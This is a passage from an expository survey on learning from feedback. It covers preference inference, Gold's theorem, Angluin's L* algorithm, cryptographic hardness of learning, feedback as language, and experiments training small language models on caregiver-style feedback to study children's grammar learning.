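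Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out these absurd ones, though it would in most scientific problems. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A complete description of someone's behaviour needs only a few extra lines of code to become any of the three explanations above, so all three are close to the simplest possible. A realistic account, they argue, needs much more information, including how strong each bias is and what counts as a bias.

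The claim that realistic accounts are more complicated is only a conjecture. The shortest description of a person's behaviour might already include what they want and how they reason, which would make the realistic account about as simple as the absurd ones. Even then, simplicity wouldn't single out the realistic account, because any account of a person who pursues certain goals imperfectly has an almost equally simple alternative, in which the person has the opposite goals and a planner that reverses them.

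Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that preferences are unknowable. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. A learner needs some of these assumptions too. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) had already assumed two specific kinds of error, false beliefs and a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. Its method infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together from their choices in simple grid worlds. A few actions often fit several explanations, but people gave the same kinds of explanation.

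Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to assume less about the form of the errors. They supposed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. Because this doesn't rule out a person who wants the opposite of what they seem to pursue and always fails to get it, they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. They tested both approaches on simulated agents with biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness, using a neural network to learn how each agent planned.

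Learning the biases could give better results than assuming the wrong ones. But the neural network's planning errors outweighed this benefit, so an exact planner with slightly wrong assumptions about rationality did better overall. The experiments therefore suggest that the impossibility result can be circumvented in principle, but that doing so is difficult even in small artificial worlds.

What we can learn from people's behaviour also depends on how they make choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning to act well. If we know only that their average loss compared with the best behaviour eventually disappears, we can infer their preferred action in each situation, but not how they rank the others. If they also choose better actions more often according to a known rule, such as the Bradley–Terry model, we can estimate the full reward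 function. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how often the person encounters each situation.

Developers can apply the assumption about known tasks to raters by giving them some questions with known answers. If a rater approves a wrong answer, the developers know this is a mistake and not a preference. They can then estimate how often the rater makes such mistakes and correct for them on other questions. But Shah and colleagues point out that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, so a rater's record on questions with known answers may be a poor guide to their mistakes on questions nobody can check.

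## How many questions and how much computation would learning take?

Gold's impossibility result no longer applies when answers have a maximum length, as they do for every real assistant. There are only finitely many strings up to any given length, so there are only finitely many possible languages. Gold proved that a learner can identify every finite class of languages from text, as *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) points out. Here the learner can guess that the language is the set of strings it has seen so far, which is correct once every string in the target language has appeared.

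But that learner only memorises. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible strings of 100 tokens, and the learner would have to see every acceptable one.

In the running example, suppose that no number is larger than a million, so the largest candidate is {0,…,1,000,000} instead of N. The earlier strategy of guessing {0,…,m}, where m is the largest number so far, now works for every target. Gold's adversary can no longer make a learner change its guess forever, but it can still force any successful learner to change its guess a million times. The length limit therefore makes learning possible, and we can measure how many examples, questions or steps of computation it takes. Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if this number is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

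### Learning an automaton by asking questions

In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that efficiently learns any regular language from two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular string is in the language. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a guess at the whole language, and the teacher either confirms it or gives a counterexample, which is a string that the guess wrongly includes or leaves out.

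The learner's guesses are finite automata, which accept a string if they finish reading it in an accepting state. L* works out the states by comparing beginnings of strings. If adding the same ending to two beginnings produces one correct string and one incorrect string, the beginnings must lead to different states.

*Exactly Learning Regular Languages with Membership and Equivalence Queries* (Worrell, 2017) describes a version of the algorithm that includes Rivest and Schapire's later improvements. The learner keeps a list of string beginnings, one for each state it has found, and a list of endings it uses as tests.

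1. Both lists start with only the empty string.
2. The learner extends each beginning by each symbol of the alphabet. If an extended string behaves differently from every beginning on the list, the learner adds it as a new state. It repeats this until it finds no more.
3. It builds an automaton from these states and presents it to the teacher.
4. If the teacher gives a counterexample, the learner uses it to find a new state and a new test, then returns to step 2.

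Suppose the target is the set of strings of a's and b's with an even number of a's.

| Question | Answer | What the learner concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Empty string | yes | The first state is accepting |
| a | no | Reading a leads to a second state, which is not accepting |
| b | yes | Reading b in the first state changes nothing |
| aa | yes | Reading a in the second state leads back to the first |
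| ab | no | Reading b in the second state changes nothing |

The resulting automaton has two states and is correct. The learner has used five membership queries and one equivalence query.

Now suppose the number of a's must be a multiple of three. The answer for aa is "no", so the learner can't yet distinguish aa from a. Its first automaton accepts only strings with no a's, and the teacher might reply with aaa. Adding an a to aa gives a correct string, but adding an a to a does not, so the learner concludes that a and aa lead to different states. After five more membership queries, it has the correct automaton with three states.

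Every counterexample reveals at least one new state, so the learner never needs more equivalence queries than the number of states, m, in the smallest automaton for the target. If the alphabet has k symbols and the longest counterexample has length n, the number of membership queries is at most

m²(1 + k) + m log₂ n.

For an automaton with 100 states, two symbols and counterexamples of up to 1,000 symbols, this comes to about 31,000 membership queries and 100 equivalence queries. Angluin's original algorithm is also efficient, with a running time polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample, according to *An Optimal Parallel Algorithm for Learning DFA* by Balcázar, Díaz and colleagues.

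Neither kind of question is enough on its own. *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* (Angluin, 1990) proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all finite automata from equivalence queries alone. Learning from membership queries alone can also take exponentially long, because an automaton may have a state that only one string reaches.

### Learning from labels that someone else has chosen

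L* is efficient because it chooses which strings to ask about. Gold proved in 1978 that when a learner is instead given a fixed set of labelled strings, finding the smallest automaton that fits them is NP-hard. This means that a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and nobody has found such a method.

The hard part is finding a small automaton. The learner can easily build a large one that memorises the labels, but it would be of little use on new strings. Finding an automaton whose size is at most a fixed power of the smallest possible size is also NP-hard. The problem becomes easy if every string up to a sufficient length is labelled, but NP-hard again if even a small fixed fraction of those labels are missing. A missing label may be the one that distinguishes two states, and a learner that can't ask for it has to search through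 the possibilities.

This is consistent with Gold's theorem about the informant. A learner can try every automaton in order of size and will eventually settle on the target, but the search may take exponentially many steps.

Kearns and Valiant showed that predicting the labels of random strings can be as hard as breaking well-known ciphers, even if the learner doesn't have to produce a small automaton. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (Angluin and Kharitonov, 1991) contrasts this with L*, an algorithm that makes the same prediction task easy when the learner can ask membership queries. The hardness result is for the worst case, so it doesn't rule out good predictions on the labels that people actually collect.

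### One correct string among a million

Suppose that only one string of 20 bits is acceptable, as with a password. An automaton with 22 states can recognise it, but a learner that only asks membership queries may need 1,048,575 queries to find it. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) gives the argument for strings of any length. An adversary can answer "no" until only one string remains, and each "no" rules out just one of the 2^20 candidates. If the password is random, the learner still needs about half a million queries on average, while one demonstration would reveal it.

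Whether a counterexample helps depends on what the learner is allowed to guess. If the learner must guess a single string, the teacher can reply with that same string, which shows only that the guess was wrong. If the learner can guess that no string is acceptable, the only possible counterexample is the password. L* makes this guess first, so it learns the password from the teacher's first reply.

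Better questions would also help. If the learner could ask whether each bit of the password is 1, 20 answers would be enough. Angluin notes that more general questions may suit human experts better in some fields. For instance, a system that learns to recognise tumours may have difficulty producing a realistic X-ray for a doctor to judge.

A pass-or-fail reward causes the same difficulty if a model almost never produces an answer that passes. Training on demonstrations can help the model produce passing answers often enough for the reward to become useful.

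People may be unable to answer equivalence queries, for the same reason as subset queries. Angluin's practical substitute tests each guess on random labelled strings and accepts it if it classifies them all correctly. The learner then has a high probability of ending with a low error rate, but no guarantee of an exact answer.

For example, suppose the learner makes at most 100 guesses, and we want at most a 5% chance that it accepts one with an error rate above 1%. Testing each guess on 760 random strings is enough. A guess that bad would pass with probability below 0.99^760, or about 0.05%, so the chance that any of up to 100 such guesses passes is below 5%.

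Rare errors make the tests much more expensive. If a model makes one error in a million answers, the chance that 100,000 judged answers include an error is

1 − (1 − 10^(−6))^100,000 ≈ 9.5%.

If a model gets one answer in a million wrong, a 95% chance of finding an error takes about three million judged answers. Yet the model would make about 1,000 errors in a billion answers. The password example is almost the same case, since a guess that rejects every string is wrong on only one of the 1,048,576 possible strings.

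Testers can find errors with far fewer tests if they know which subjects to check. An error that affects one in a million ordinary answers might affect one in a hundred answers on a particular subject. In that case, 300 tests on that subject have a 95% chance of finding it.

### When membership queries do not help

Some languages remain hard to learn even if the learner can choose its questions. Angluin and Kharitonov considered a learner that can make as many membership queries as it has time for and request random labelled strings, and must then predict the label of a new random string. They proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time learner can do this reliably for several important classes of languages. One is the context-free languages, when the learner's time limit depends on the size of the grammar. Another is the class of languages made up of the strings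 that several finite automata all accept, even though L* can learn each automaton separately.

The proof treats learning as code-breaking. It uses a cipher that encrypts single bits with a public key, and the target language is the set of encrypted messages that decrypt to 1. A membership query is then a request to decrypt a message. Some ciphers are designed to stay secure even if an attacker can get any messages decrypted before receiving the one to break. The attacker can also produce random labelled examples by encrypting bits with the public key. A successful learner could therefore be used to break the cipher, so if the cipher is secure, no such learner exists. The result applies to any class that can describe the decryption rule concisely.

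Angluin and Kharitonov's second result concerns formulas in conjunctive normal form, which join several "or" clauses with "and". They considered a version of each language in which every string must also carry a valid digital signature. The learner can't forge signatures, so the answer is always "no" when it asks about a new string it made up. It can otherwise ask only about strings it has already seen with labels, so it learns nothing new from its questions. If secure signatures exist, these formulas are either efficiently learnable without membership queries or not efficiently learnable even with them, apart from some technical limits on formula size and the complexity of the source. The result leaves open whether queries help when the learner could generate the random strings itself.

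L* can also lose its advantage if the learner can ask only about certain strings. Angluin and Kharitonov showed that, under the same cryptographic assumptions, finite automata can become hard to learn when the strings are restricted. This matters for human feedback because people may be unable to judge the strange or meaningless strings that would help an algorithm most.

The first result holds if any one of three problems has no polynomial-time solution:

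- factoring Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4;
- reversing RSA encryption without the secret key;
- deciding whether a number is a quadratic residue, meaning the remainder left by some perfect square, when the divisor is a product of large primes.

A polynomial-time factoring algorithm would solve all three. In November 2026 there were rumours that OpenAI or Anthropic had found one. As of 29 November, America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), which tracks the evidence, listed no named source, published method or broken key of realistic size. No such algorithm was public in early December, so the assumptions still stand, though they remain unproven.

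Published attacks on RSA have improved. Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that in September 2026 Stephen Weis used Claude to adapt factoring software and factored an 896-bit number in ten days. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, describes cheaper attacks on older keys, though keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Google Research published factoring results on 25 November, but *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) notes that they concern subexponential algorithms, whose running time still grows faster than any polynomial. None of this affects Angluin and Kharitonov's theorem, which depends on how quickly the running time grows, not on whether a particular key is safe.

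A new algorithm could also do the reverse, undermining the theorem while leaving current keys safe. *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?*, from IlSoftware.it, gives the example of a method that takes n^10 steps to factor an n-bit number. This is polynomial, but breaking a 2,048-bit key would take about 41 million years at a billion billion steps per second. Even then, the first result could still hold if another suitable cipher had a simple enough decryption rule. The second result needs only a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse, which doesn't have to involve factoring.

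### How many examples a generator may need

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator succeeds on every countable class of infinite languages, but it may need an enormous number of examples. In *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025) asked how many examples are enough for every target in a finite class. The number depends on the closure dimension, which for a finite class is the size of the largest finite intersection of languages in the class.

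Languages with very short descriptions can have a huge but finite overlap. If the two languages in the earlier example shared a trillion numbers instead of only 1, 2 and 3, the number of distinct examples needed would rise from four to a trillion and one.

Arenas and colleagues found such overlaps in several well-known classes. One example uses the symbols 1 to n. In the first language, every odd symbol appears at most once in a string and every even symbol appears at least once. The second language reverses these rules. Both languages are infinite, but they share only the strings in which every symbol appears exactly once. There are n! of these, about 3.6 million for ten symbols and more than two billion billion for twenty. Both languages are locally threshold testable, so whether a string belongs depends only on how it begins and ends and on how often certain short sequences appear in it,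 counted up to some limit. For finite classes of such languages, the number of examples needed is at most exponential in a power of the total size of their descriptions.

For regular languages in general, the number of examples needed can be double exponential, meaning that the exponent grows exponentially. Arenas and colleagues construct a class of just eight languages for which 2^256 examples, or about 10^77, are not enough. Pattern languages can also require many examples, although a learner can identify all of them from text when variables stand for non-empty strings. One pair of pattern languages shares exactly 2^n strings, although the longer pattern has only 44n symbols.

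Every pair of infinite context-free languages has some sufficient number of examples, since every finite class of languages does, but no program can compute such a number for every pair. Arenas and colleagues show how to turn any program into two grammars that share exactly 2^t strings if the program stops after t steps. A method for calculating how many examples are enough would therefore give a limit on how long the program could run before stopping. We could then run it for that long to find out whether it ever stops, but no general method can determine this.

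These results assume an adversary who chooses the worst examples and a generator that receives no feedback. Membership queries can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. In the example with symbols 1 to n, the learner can ask about the string that contains every symbol once and then a second 2. Only the first language contains this string, so one question replaces millions of examples. For the class of eight regular languages, seven questions are enough to identify the target. The learner repeatedly asks about a string that belongs to one remaining candidate but not to another, and every answer rules out at least one language. A program can find such strings quickly by comparing the automata.

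Arenas and colleagues also suggest that generation may be feasible in practice because the languages that models encounter may have only small finite overlaps. Nobody has established whether this is true of human language.

Learning also takes memory. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a learner that remembers only its previous guess can fail to identify the target language even when there are only three candidates. Generation needs less memory. For every countable class of infinite languages, a generator can eventually name an infinite set of valid strings from the latest example alone, provided that no example repeats infinitely often. But such a generator may cover less of the target. For finite classes, they found that storing a few well-chosen examples improves the coverage a generator can guarantee, while storing only the most recent ones doesn't.

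### What corrections and explanations save

A teacher can often save the learner many questions by giving more than a "yes" or "no". *One-shot Learners Using Negative Counterexamples and Nearest Positive Examples*, by Jain and Kinber, models a correction as the correct string closest to the learner's mistake. In the password example, one such correction reveals the whole password. In the running example, where the target is {0,1,2}, the learner could ask about 1,000 and get the reply 2, which identifies the target.

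If the target is N, however, the answer for 1,000 is "yes", and the learner still can't tell which of the sets containing 1,000 is the target. A bounded number of corrections can save a lot of time but can't make the class learnable, for the same reason that a bounded number of membership queries can't. Each correction is itself a correct string, so it eventually appears in the text anyway.

How much a more informative reply helps also depends on the class of languages. *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples* shows that a learner can identify pattern languages in polynomial time if the teacher always gives the shortest counterexample. The shortest strings in a pattern language are as long as the pattern, so they can reveal a lot about it. Always getting the shortest counterexample doesn't make regular languages easier to learn.

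Spoken or written comments can contain many kinds of information at once. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses an action and receives a comment on it. Each action has a reward that the learner never sees. The learner has a set of hypotheses, each of which determines the reward for every action, and a verifier that checks whether a hypothesis fits a comment. For example, if someone comments that a summary leaves out the main character's motives, the verifier can reject every hypothesis under which that summary is complete.

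They measure the difficulty of a problem by its transfer eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest sequence of actions that can each still teach the learner something. An action counts as teaching something if two hypotheses disagree about its reward by more than a chosen tolerance, even though the feedback that one predicts for all the earlier actions fits the other almost perfectly.

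In the main example, the learner has to find a solution with L steps, choosing from S options at each step. The reward is 1 if every step is correct and 0 otherwise. A six-digit code is a simple case, with L = 6 and S = 10. The last column shows the most replies a careful learner could need before it knows the code.

| Feedback on each attempt | Growth of the dimension | Replies for a six-digit code |
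|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is correct | S^L | 999,999 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 54 |
| What the first wrong step should have been | L | 6 |
| The complete solution | Constant | 1 |

A learner that gets only a score on the whole attempt has to try complete codes one by one. If it is told where the first mistake is, it can work on one digit at a time, with at most nine wrong tries for each. If the reply also corrects that digit, the number of possible values for each digit no longer matters.

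Xu and colleagues also prove that, by this measure, learning from comments is no harder than learning from scores if the verifier can use the comments to distinguish hypotheses at least as well as the rewards would. Their algorithm, HELiX, keeps the hypotheses that fit the comments so far. If some action is best under all of them, it takes that action. Otherwise, it tries the action with the highest reward under any remaining hypothesis. With the weakest assumptions about the verifier, the guaranteed limit on average loss per attempt falls roughly in proportion to 1/T^(1/4) after T attempts, so halving the limit takes about 16 times as many attempts. With a more informative type of verifier, halving it takes about four times as many.

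A problem can be easy even if its transfer eluder dimension is large. If a comment gives the best action but no information about the other rewards, the dimension can be infinite, but the learner can still succeed immediately by following the advice.

In experiments with Battleship and Minesweeper, a version of HELiX built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more reward than the same model choosing each move from a single line of reasoning. The language model had to produce the hypotheses and score the actions itself, so the theorem's guarantees don't strictly apply. The model also learned only from comments in its input, and its weights didn't change.

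The guarantees also require that the comments fit the true hypothesis, on average, at least as well as they fit any other. This may not hold when raters have blind spots.

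## Does conversational feedback teach grammar to children and to small language models?

Psychologists know Gold's theorem mainly from a debate about how children learn to speak. Children hear mostly correct sentences and few explicit corrections. If correct sentences aren't enough to identify a language, something else must limit the languages children consider, and many linguists have concluded that children are born with that constraint. Others reply that parents do react to errors, though usually indirectly. Researchers can't raise a child without these reactions to see whether they matter, but they can train small language models on one kind of reaction at a time.

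### The argument for innate knowledge

A child learning English could come to accept every English sentence plus some extra ones, such as "Kicked Mary the boy". No correct English sentence would reveal the mistake, yet children don't end up speaking an enlarged English of this kind. Explaining why is known as the logical problem of language acquisition. Johnson sets out the argument that people usually build on it with the help of Gold's theorem:

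1. If nothing limits the languages a child can consider, then either children receive negative evidence (information about which sentences are wrong) or human languages are unlearnable.
2. Any such limits must be innate.
3. Children don't receive negative evidence.
4. Human languages are learnable.
5. Therefore, innate limits guide language learning.

This is one form of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument that children know more about their language than they could have worked out from what they hear.

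Some critics deny the third premise because they think children could use indirect negative evidence. Johnson agrees that this evidence could solve the everyday problem, though not Gold's, so the two problems are different. The theorem doesn't support the second premise either, because Gold's model doesn't represent whether knowledge is innate.

Noam Chomsky, who believes that much of grammar is innate, objected instead that research in Gold's tradition deals with sets of sentences and ignores both the speaker's mind and the structure of the sentences. Johnson replies that a guess in the model can represent a state of mind as easily as a set. Adding structure doesn't help the learner, because a learner that can't find the right set of sentences can't find both that set and the right structures.

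Johnson's own objection is that "learnable" has two meanings. Languages are identifiable if some learner satisfies Gold's definition. Johnson calls them acquirable if almost any normal child in almost any normal environment learns the language, or something close enough to it, between about ages one and five.

Unlike Gold's identifiability, acquirability sets a time limit. Johnson cites an estimate that children have acquired their language after hearing about 4.3 million sentences. Under Gold's rules, no fixed limit can work even for two languages that share a single sentence, because an adversary can repeat that sentence until the limit passes and then continue with whichever language the learner hasn't named. But acquirability doesn't require success on every text, as identifiability does, so neither property implies the other.

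The argument therefore fails on either reading. If "learnable" means acquirable, the fourth premise is plainly true, but Gold's theorem doesn't support the first. If it means identifiable, the theorem supports the first premise, but children's success doesn't establish the fourth, since no child has to learn from every possible text. Johnson concludes that the theorem shows neither that children need negative evidence nor that human languages must have special properties. Children may still have innate knowledge of grammar, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

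Corrections from parents would not change this conclusion. A child receives a finite number of them, and yes-or-no verdicts that eventually stop can't make any new class of languages identifiable, by the earlier argument about bounded queries. Whether parents correct their children is a question about how real children learn, which only observation can answer.

### How parents react to errors

In 1970 Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon published a study of three children, known as Adam, Eve and Sarah, whose conversations at home Brown's team had recorded. They compared what parents said after grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and found that approval depended on whether the child's statement was true, not on its grammar. When Eve said "Mama isn't boy, he a girl", her mother agreed. When Sarah said, grammatically, "There's the animal farmhouse", her mother objected, because the building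 was a lighthouse. A learner who took these replies as labels for grammaticality would have been wrong about both sentences.

In the 1980s several teams looked for subtler reactions and found that parents respond differently to errors on average. They are somewhat more likely, for example, to repeat or query an ungrammatical sentence. Gary Marcus argued in 1993 that children are unlikely to need this "noisy feedback". If parents rephrase 20% of ungrammatical sentences and 12% of grammatical ones, a rephrasing multiplies the odds that the sentence was wrong by only 20/12, or about 1.7, and the absence of one barely lowers them. Marcus estimated that a child would have to repeat the same sentence word for word more than 85 times to conclude that it was ungrammatical. He added that no type of noisy feedback reaches all children, at all ages, for all kinds of error, so it can't be what every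 child depends on.

The estimate of 85 repetitions assumes that the child judges each sentence separately. A child who groups sentences by construction can learn from far weaker evidence. With the same illustrative rates, 500 sentences that lack a subject would draw about 100 rephrasings, and 500 complete ones about 60. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a thousand. But, as with indirect negative evidence, this works only if the learner already groups sentences in suitable ways, and the two sides disagree about where that ability comes from.

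Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark argued in 2003 that some reactions are much clearer than this. If a child says "He falled" and a parent asks "He fell?", the two sentences mean the same thing, so the difference in wording shows the child where the error is and what to say instead. They studied five children between the ages of two and four, three learning English and two learning French. Adults reformulated the children's errors significantly more often than they repeated correct utterances, at similar rates for errors of pronunciation, word form, vocabulary and syntax. The children often repeated the corrected part or acknowledged it, and they rejected reformulations that had misunderstood them, which suggests they were paying attention.

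Children can repeat a correction without learning from it, so Saxton, Backley and Gallaway (2005) recorded children twice, 12 weeks apart. They reported that corrective replies were associated with later improvement for only three of the 13 kinds of error they examined. This is some evidence of a lasting effect, but the correlation doesn't show that the replies caused the improvement.

Larger collections of transcripts have confirmed that the indirect signals exist. *Communicative Feedback in Response to Children's Grammatical Errors* (Nikolaus, Prévot and Fourtassi, 2023) found that caregivers are more likely to acknowledge an utterance, with a word such as "okay", when it is grammatical, and more likely to ask for clarification when it is not. Children's grammar also improves in the turn after such a request. In an example from *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback* (Fourtassi, 2026),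 a child says "Need some milk", the caregiver replies "Hm?", and the child tries again with "I need some milk".

Researchers still disagree about how to describe the feedback children receive. *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* contrasts children with chatbots, which receive negative evidence from human raters. It argues that no child systematically receives negative feedback on constructions missing from the language, and that corrections often concern sounds or meanings. *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning* (Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen, 2025) instead describes children's learning as fundamentally interactive, guided by continuous feedback and social cues. These positions are closer than they seem, because parents can provide useful statistical cues without systematically correcting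 anything. It is still unclear whether learners can use those cues to improve their grammar.

### Training a model on requests for clarification

Nikolaus and Fourtassi (2026) addressed this question with a version of RLHF in *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*. They first trained small language models on what adults say to children. They also trained a separate reward model on real conversations to predict whether a caregiver would respond to a child's utterance by asking for clarification. The language models then produced their own utterances, and reinforcement learning raised the probability of those that were unlikely to prompt such a request.

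After this training, the models produced more grammatical utterances than models trained only on the adults' speech, but they did no better on standard tests of grammar. These tests use minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The dogs in the park are jumping" and "The dog in the park are jumping". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The main tests of this kind are BLiMP and Zorro. Zorro uses a vocabulary suited to models trained on speech to children.

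### Four kinds of feedback compared

Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, applied the same method to four kinds of reaction. They trained a two-layer version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 100,000, one million or ten million words of adults' speech from CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with children. They repeated the training from different random starting points and sampled up to 10,000 utterances per run. They then used a classifier built for children's conversations to judge whether each utterance was grammatical.

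The table gives the estimated change in the percentage of grammatical utterances, compared with models trained on text alone. Communicative feedback, one of the four kinds, has two parts, listed separately.

| Reply that the reward model looks for | After 1 million words | After 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Reuses the utterance's grammatical structure | +7.7 points | +6.0 points |
| Doesn't ask for clarification | +5.0 | +3.1 |
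| Acknowledges the utterance | +1.7 (not significant) | +1.7 (not significant) |
| Expresses warmth or approval | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Stays close to the utterance's meaning | −9.2 | −6.1 |

These figures allow for differences in utterance length and in the number of non-words. Models initially trained on only 100,000 words produced many non-words, and their results were much noisier.

Reuse of structure helped the most. Liu and colleagues measured this reuse by labelling each word with its part of speech and checking which pairs of neighbouring labels appear in both turns. If a child says "I want milk" and a parent answers "You want juice", both sentences contain a pronoun followed by a verb and a verb followed by a noun, so the overlap is complete. If the child leaves out "I", only one of the parent's two pairs matches. Parents nearly always speak grammatically, so their sentences overlap more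 with a child's grammatical utterances than with ungrammatical ones, even if the parents aren't trying to teach.

Marcus had anticipated this kind of result, warning that noisy feedback might be an artefact of defining parents' replies by comparison with what the child said. A parent who speaks grammatically can repeat a child's sentence exactly only if it was grammatical. That is a good reason not to call the overlap correction, but a learner can still use a reliable association whatever its cause, as the model did.

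Rewarding closeness in meaning probably does harm because of reformulations. If a child says "He a lion" and the parent answers "He is a lion", the two sentences mean the same, so the reward model learns to score the faulty sentence highly. Liu and colleagues suggest this explanation but haven't tested it. If it is right, training turned the reply that Chouinard and Clark considered most instructive into a high score for the error. The language model received only that score, without the parent's words, which contained the missing "is".

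Rewarding warmth and closeness in meaning may help with things other than grammar. Compared with the text-only models, models rewarded for warm replies produced longer utterances, and those rewarded for closeness in meaning used more content words.

### Better sentences without better test scores

None of the four kinds of feedback reliably improved scores on BLiMP or Zorro. To check whether the method could improve them, Liu and colleagues trained an idealised reward model on labelled sentences from the two tests. Training the language models with this reward raised their test scores and made the sentences they produced more grammatical. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach grammar when the reward reflects grammatical knowledge. This result is an upper limit on what feedback could achieve, not an estimate for realistic feedback, because the reward model had learned from the test answers.

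The models may have learned to stay with safe sentences, which could explain the difference between production and test scores. After training on structural overlap, typical outputs included "he is a turtle" and "i am a monkey". A model can make fewer errors by using such patterns more often, without learning anything about the constructions it avoids. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator succeeds similarly by drawing on a part of the language that is certain to be valid. However, the idealised reward produced some of the least varied vocabulary and the best test scores, so a narrower range of sentences doesn't rule out real learning.

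The tests may also target the wrong errors. Fourtassi reports that at least 40% of children's ungrammatical utterances leave out an obligatory element, as in "Need some milk", and that BLiMP and Zorro don't target errors of this type. Feedback can act only on sentences the learner produces, so a model that never attempts a complicated question gets no reaction to one, however informative its caregivers are. Liu and colleagues propose building tests around the errors that children and models make, which would show whether the improvement extends to new sentences of the same type.

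### Language models as teachers

The BabyLM Challenge is an annual competition to train language models on roughly the amount of language a child encounters. In 2025 it added a track for learning through interaction, in which a larger model could act as a teacher. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, describe the rules:

- The student could receive at most 100 million words, including everything the teacher wrote for it, and could produce at most 100 million words itself.
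- Counting repeated passes over the same material, it could see up to a billion words.
- The teacher had to be one of three small Llama models or a model with fewer than a billion parameters. It could give scores, comments or new text, but the student couldn't have access to its internal states or word probabilities.

The organisers' baseline resembled learning from reformulations. A student model with the GPT-2 Small architecture continued a passage, and the teacher rewrote the continuation to make it more grammatical, coherent and relevant. The student was trained first on the corrected text and then to prefer the teacher's version to its own.

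*Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), the winning entry, used scores instead. After ordinary training on text, the student wrote about 331,000 stories, all from the same two-line opening. The teacher rated each story for readability, coherence and creativity, and the student learned to raise the sum of these ratings plus a small bonus for length.

The table compares these systems with two that learned from text alone. The language score combines tests of grammar, knowledge and comprehension. The human-likeness score measures how well a model matches human data, such as reading times and the way people inflect invented words.

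| System | Language score | Human-likeness score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, text only | 55.4 | 17.1 |
| GPT-2 Small, teacher's rewrites | 54.1 | 20.4 |
| GPT-2 Small, teacher's story ratings | 54.4 | 20.8 |
| GPT-BERT, text only | 62.7 | 24.2 |

GPT-BERT has a different design and training objective, so its lead doesn't measure the value of interaction. The three versions of GPT-2 Small give a fairer comparison. Among them, interaction went with slightly lower language scores and higher human-likeness. Most of the difference in human-likeness probably has another cause, at least for the winning entry, because Mayer Martins and colleagues found that the story ratings barely changed most of its measures. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that interaction is not yet as effective as training on natural text.

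Mayer Martins and colleagues also report that a student trained on 90 million words of text, which then took in one million words during the storytelling phase, earned higher ratings than one trained on 500 million words of text alone. They equate the million words of interaction with 410 million words of reading. But the first student had trained with the same teacher that gave these ratings, and on the same story opening. It also had to write about 20 million words, and the storytelling phase took more than twice as much computing time as the full initial training on text. Grammar scores hardly changed. The clearest improvement on an independent test was in tracking objects as they move between boxes, from 30.3% to 33.1%, which makes sense for a model learning to tell coherent stories.

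BabyLM (2026) merged the interaction track into the challenge's two main tracks, for models trained on up to 100 million or 10 million words, so interactive systems have no separate ranking that year.

### Feedback on taking part in a conversation

Several other experiments rewarded models for being good conversational partners. Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, trained a model on ten million words of dialogue between children and caregivers. They then showed it about 18,000 pairs of replies to a caregiver. In each pair, the preferred reply was the child's real one, and the other was a random child's utterance of the same length.

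On new pairs of this kind, the model's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 68.4%. Its score fell from 56.1% to 55.6% on BLiMP and from 65.5% to 64.8% on Zorro. This isn't surprising, because a model can learn from a comparison only how the two replies differ, and the rejected replies were wrong for the conversation but not necessarily ungrammatical. Padovani and colleagues also tried four rewards based on a larger model's replies or judgements, including word overlap and similarity in meaning. All four slightly lowered the model's accuracy on the dialogue pairs, and none clearly improved its grammar.

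*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues, 2025) tested successful communication as a reward, with a similar result. One model summarised a passage, and a second had to answer a question using only the summary. Rewarding the first model when the second answered correctly changed how the first wrote, but not its scores on language tests. A summary can be understood despite grammatical mistakes, as children's sentences often are.

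In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (Salhan, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a large teacher model rewrote the student's replies in conversations based on recorded telephone calls, making them more coherent and less repetitive. The student learned to prefer the rewritten versions, and its replies became more grammatical and better connected. Adapting the teacher's language to the student's level added little. Unlike a rating, a rewritten reply shows the student what it should have said, so the improvement could have come from seeing good replies, from learning to reject bad ones, or from both.

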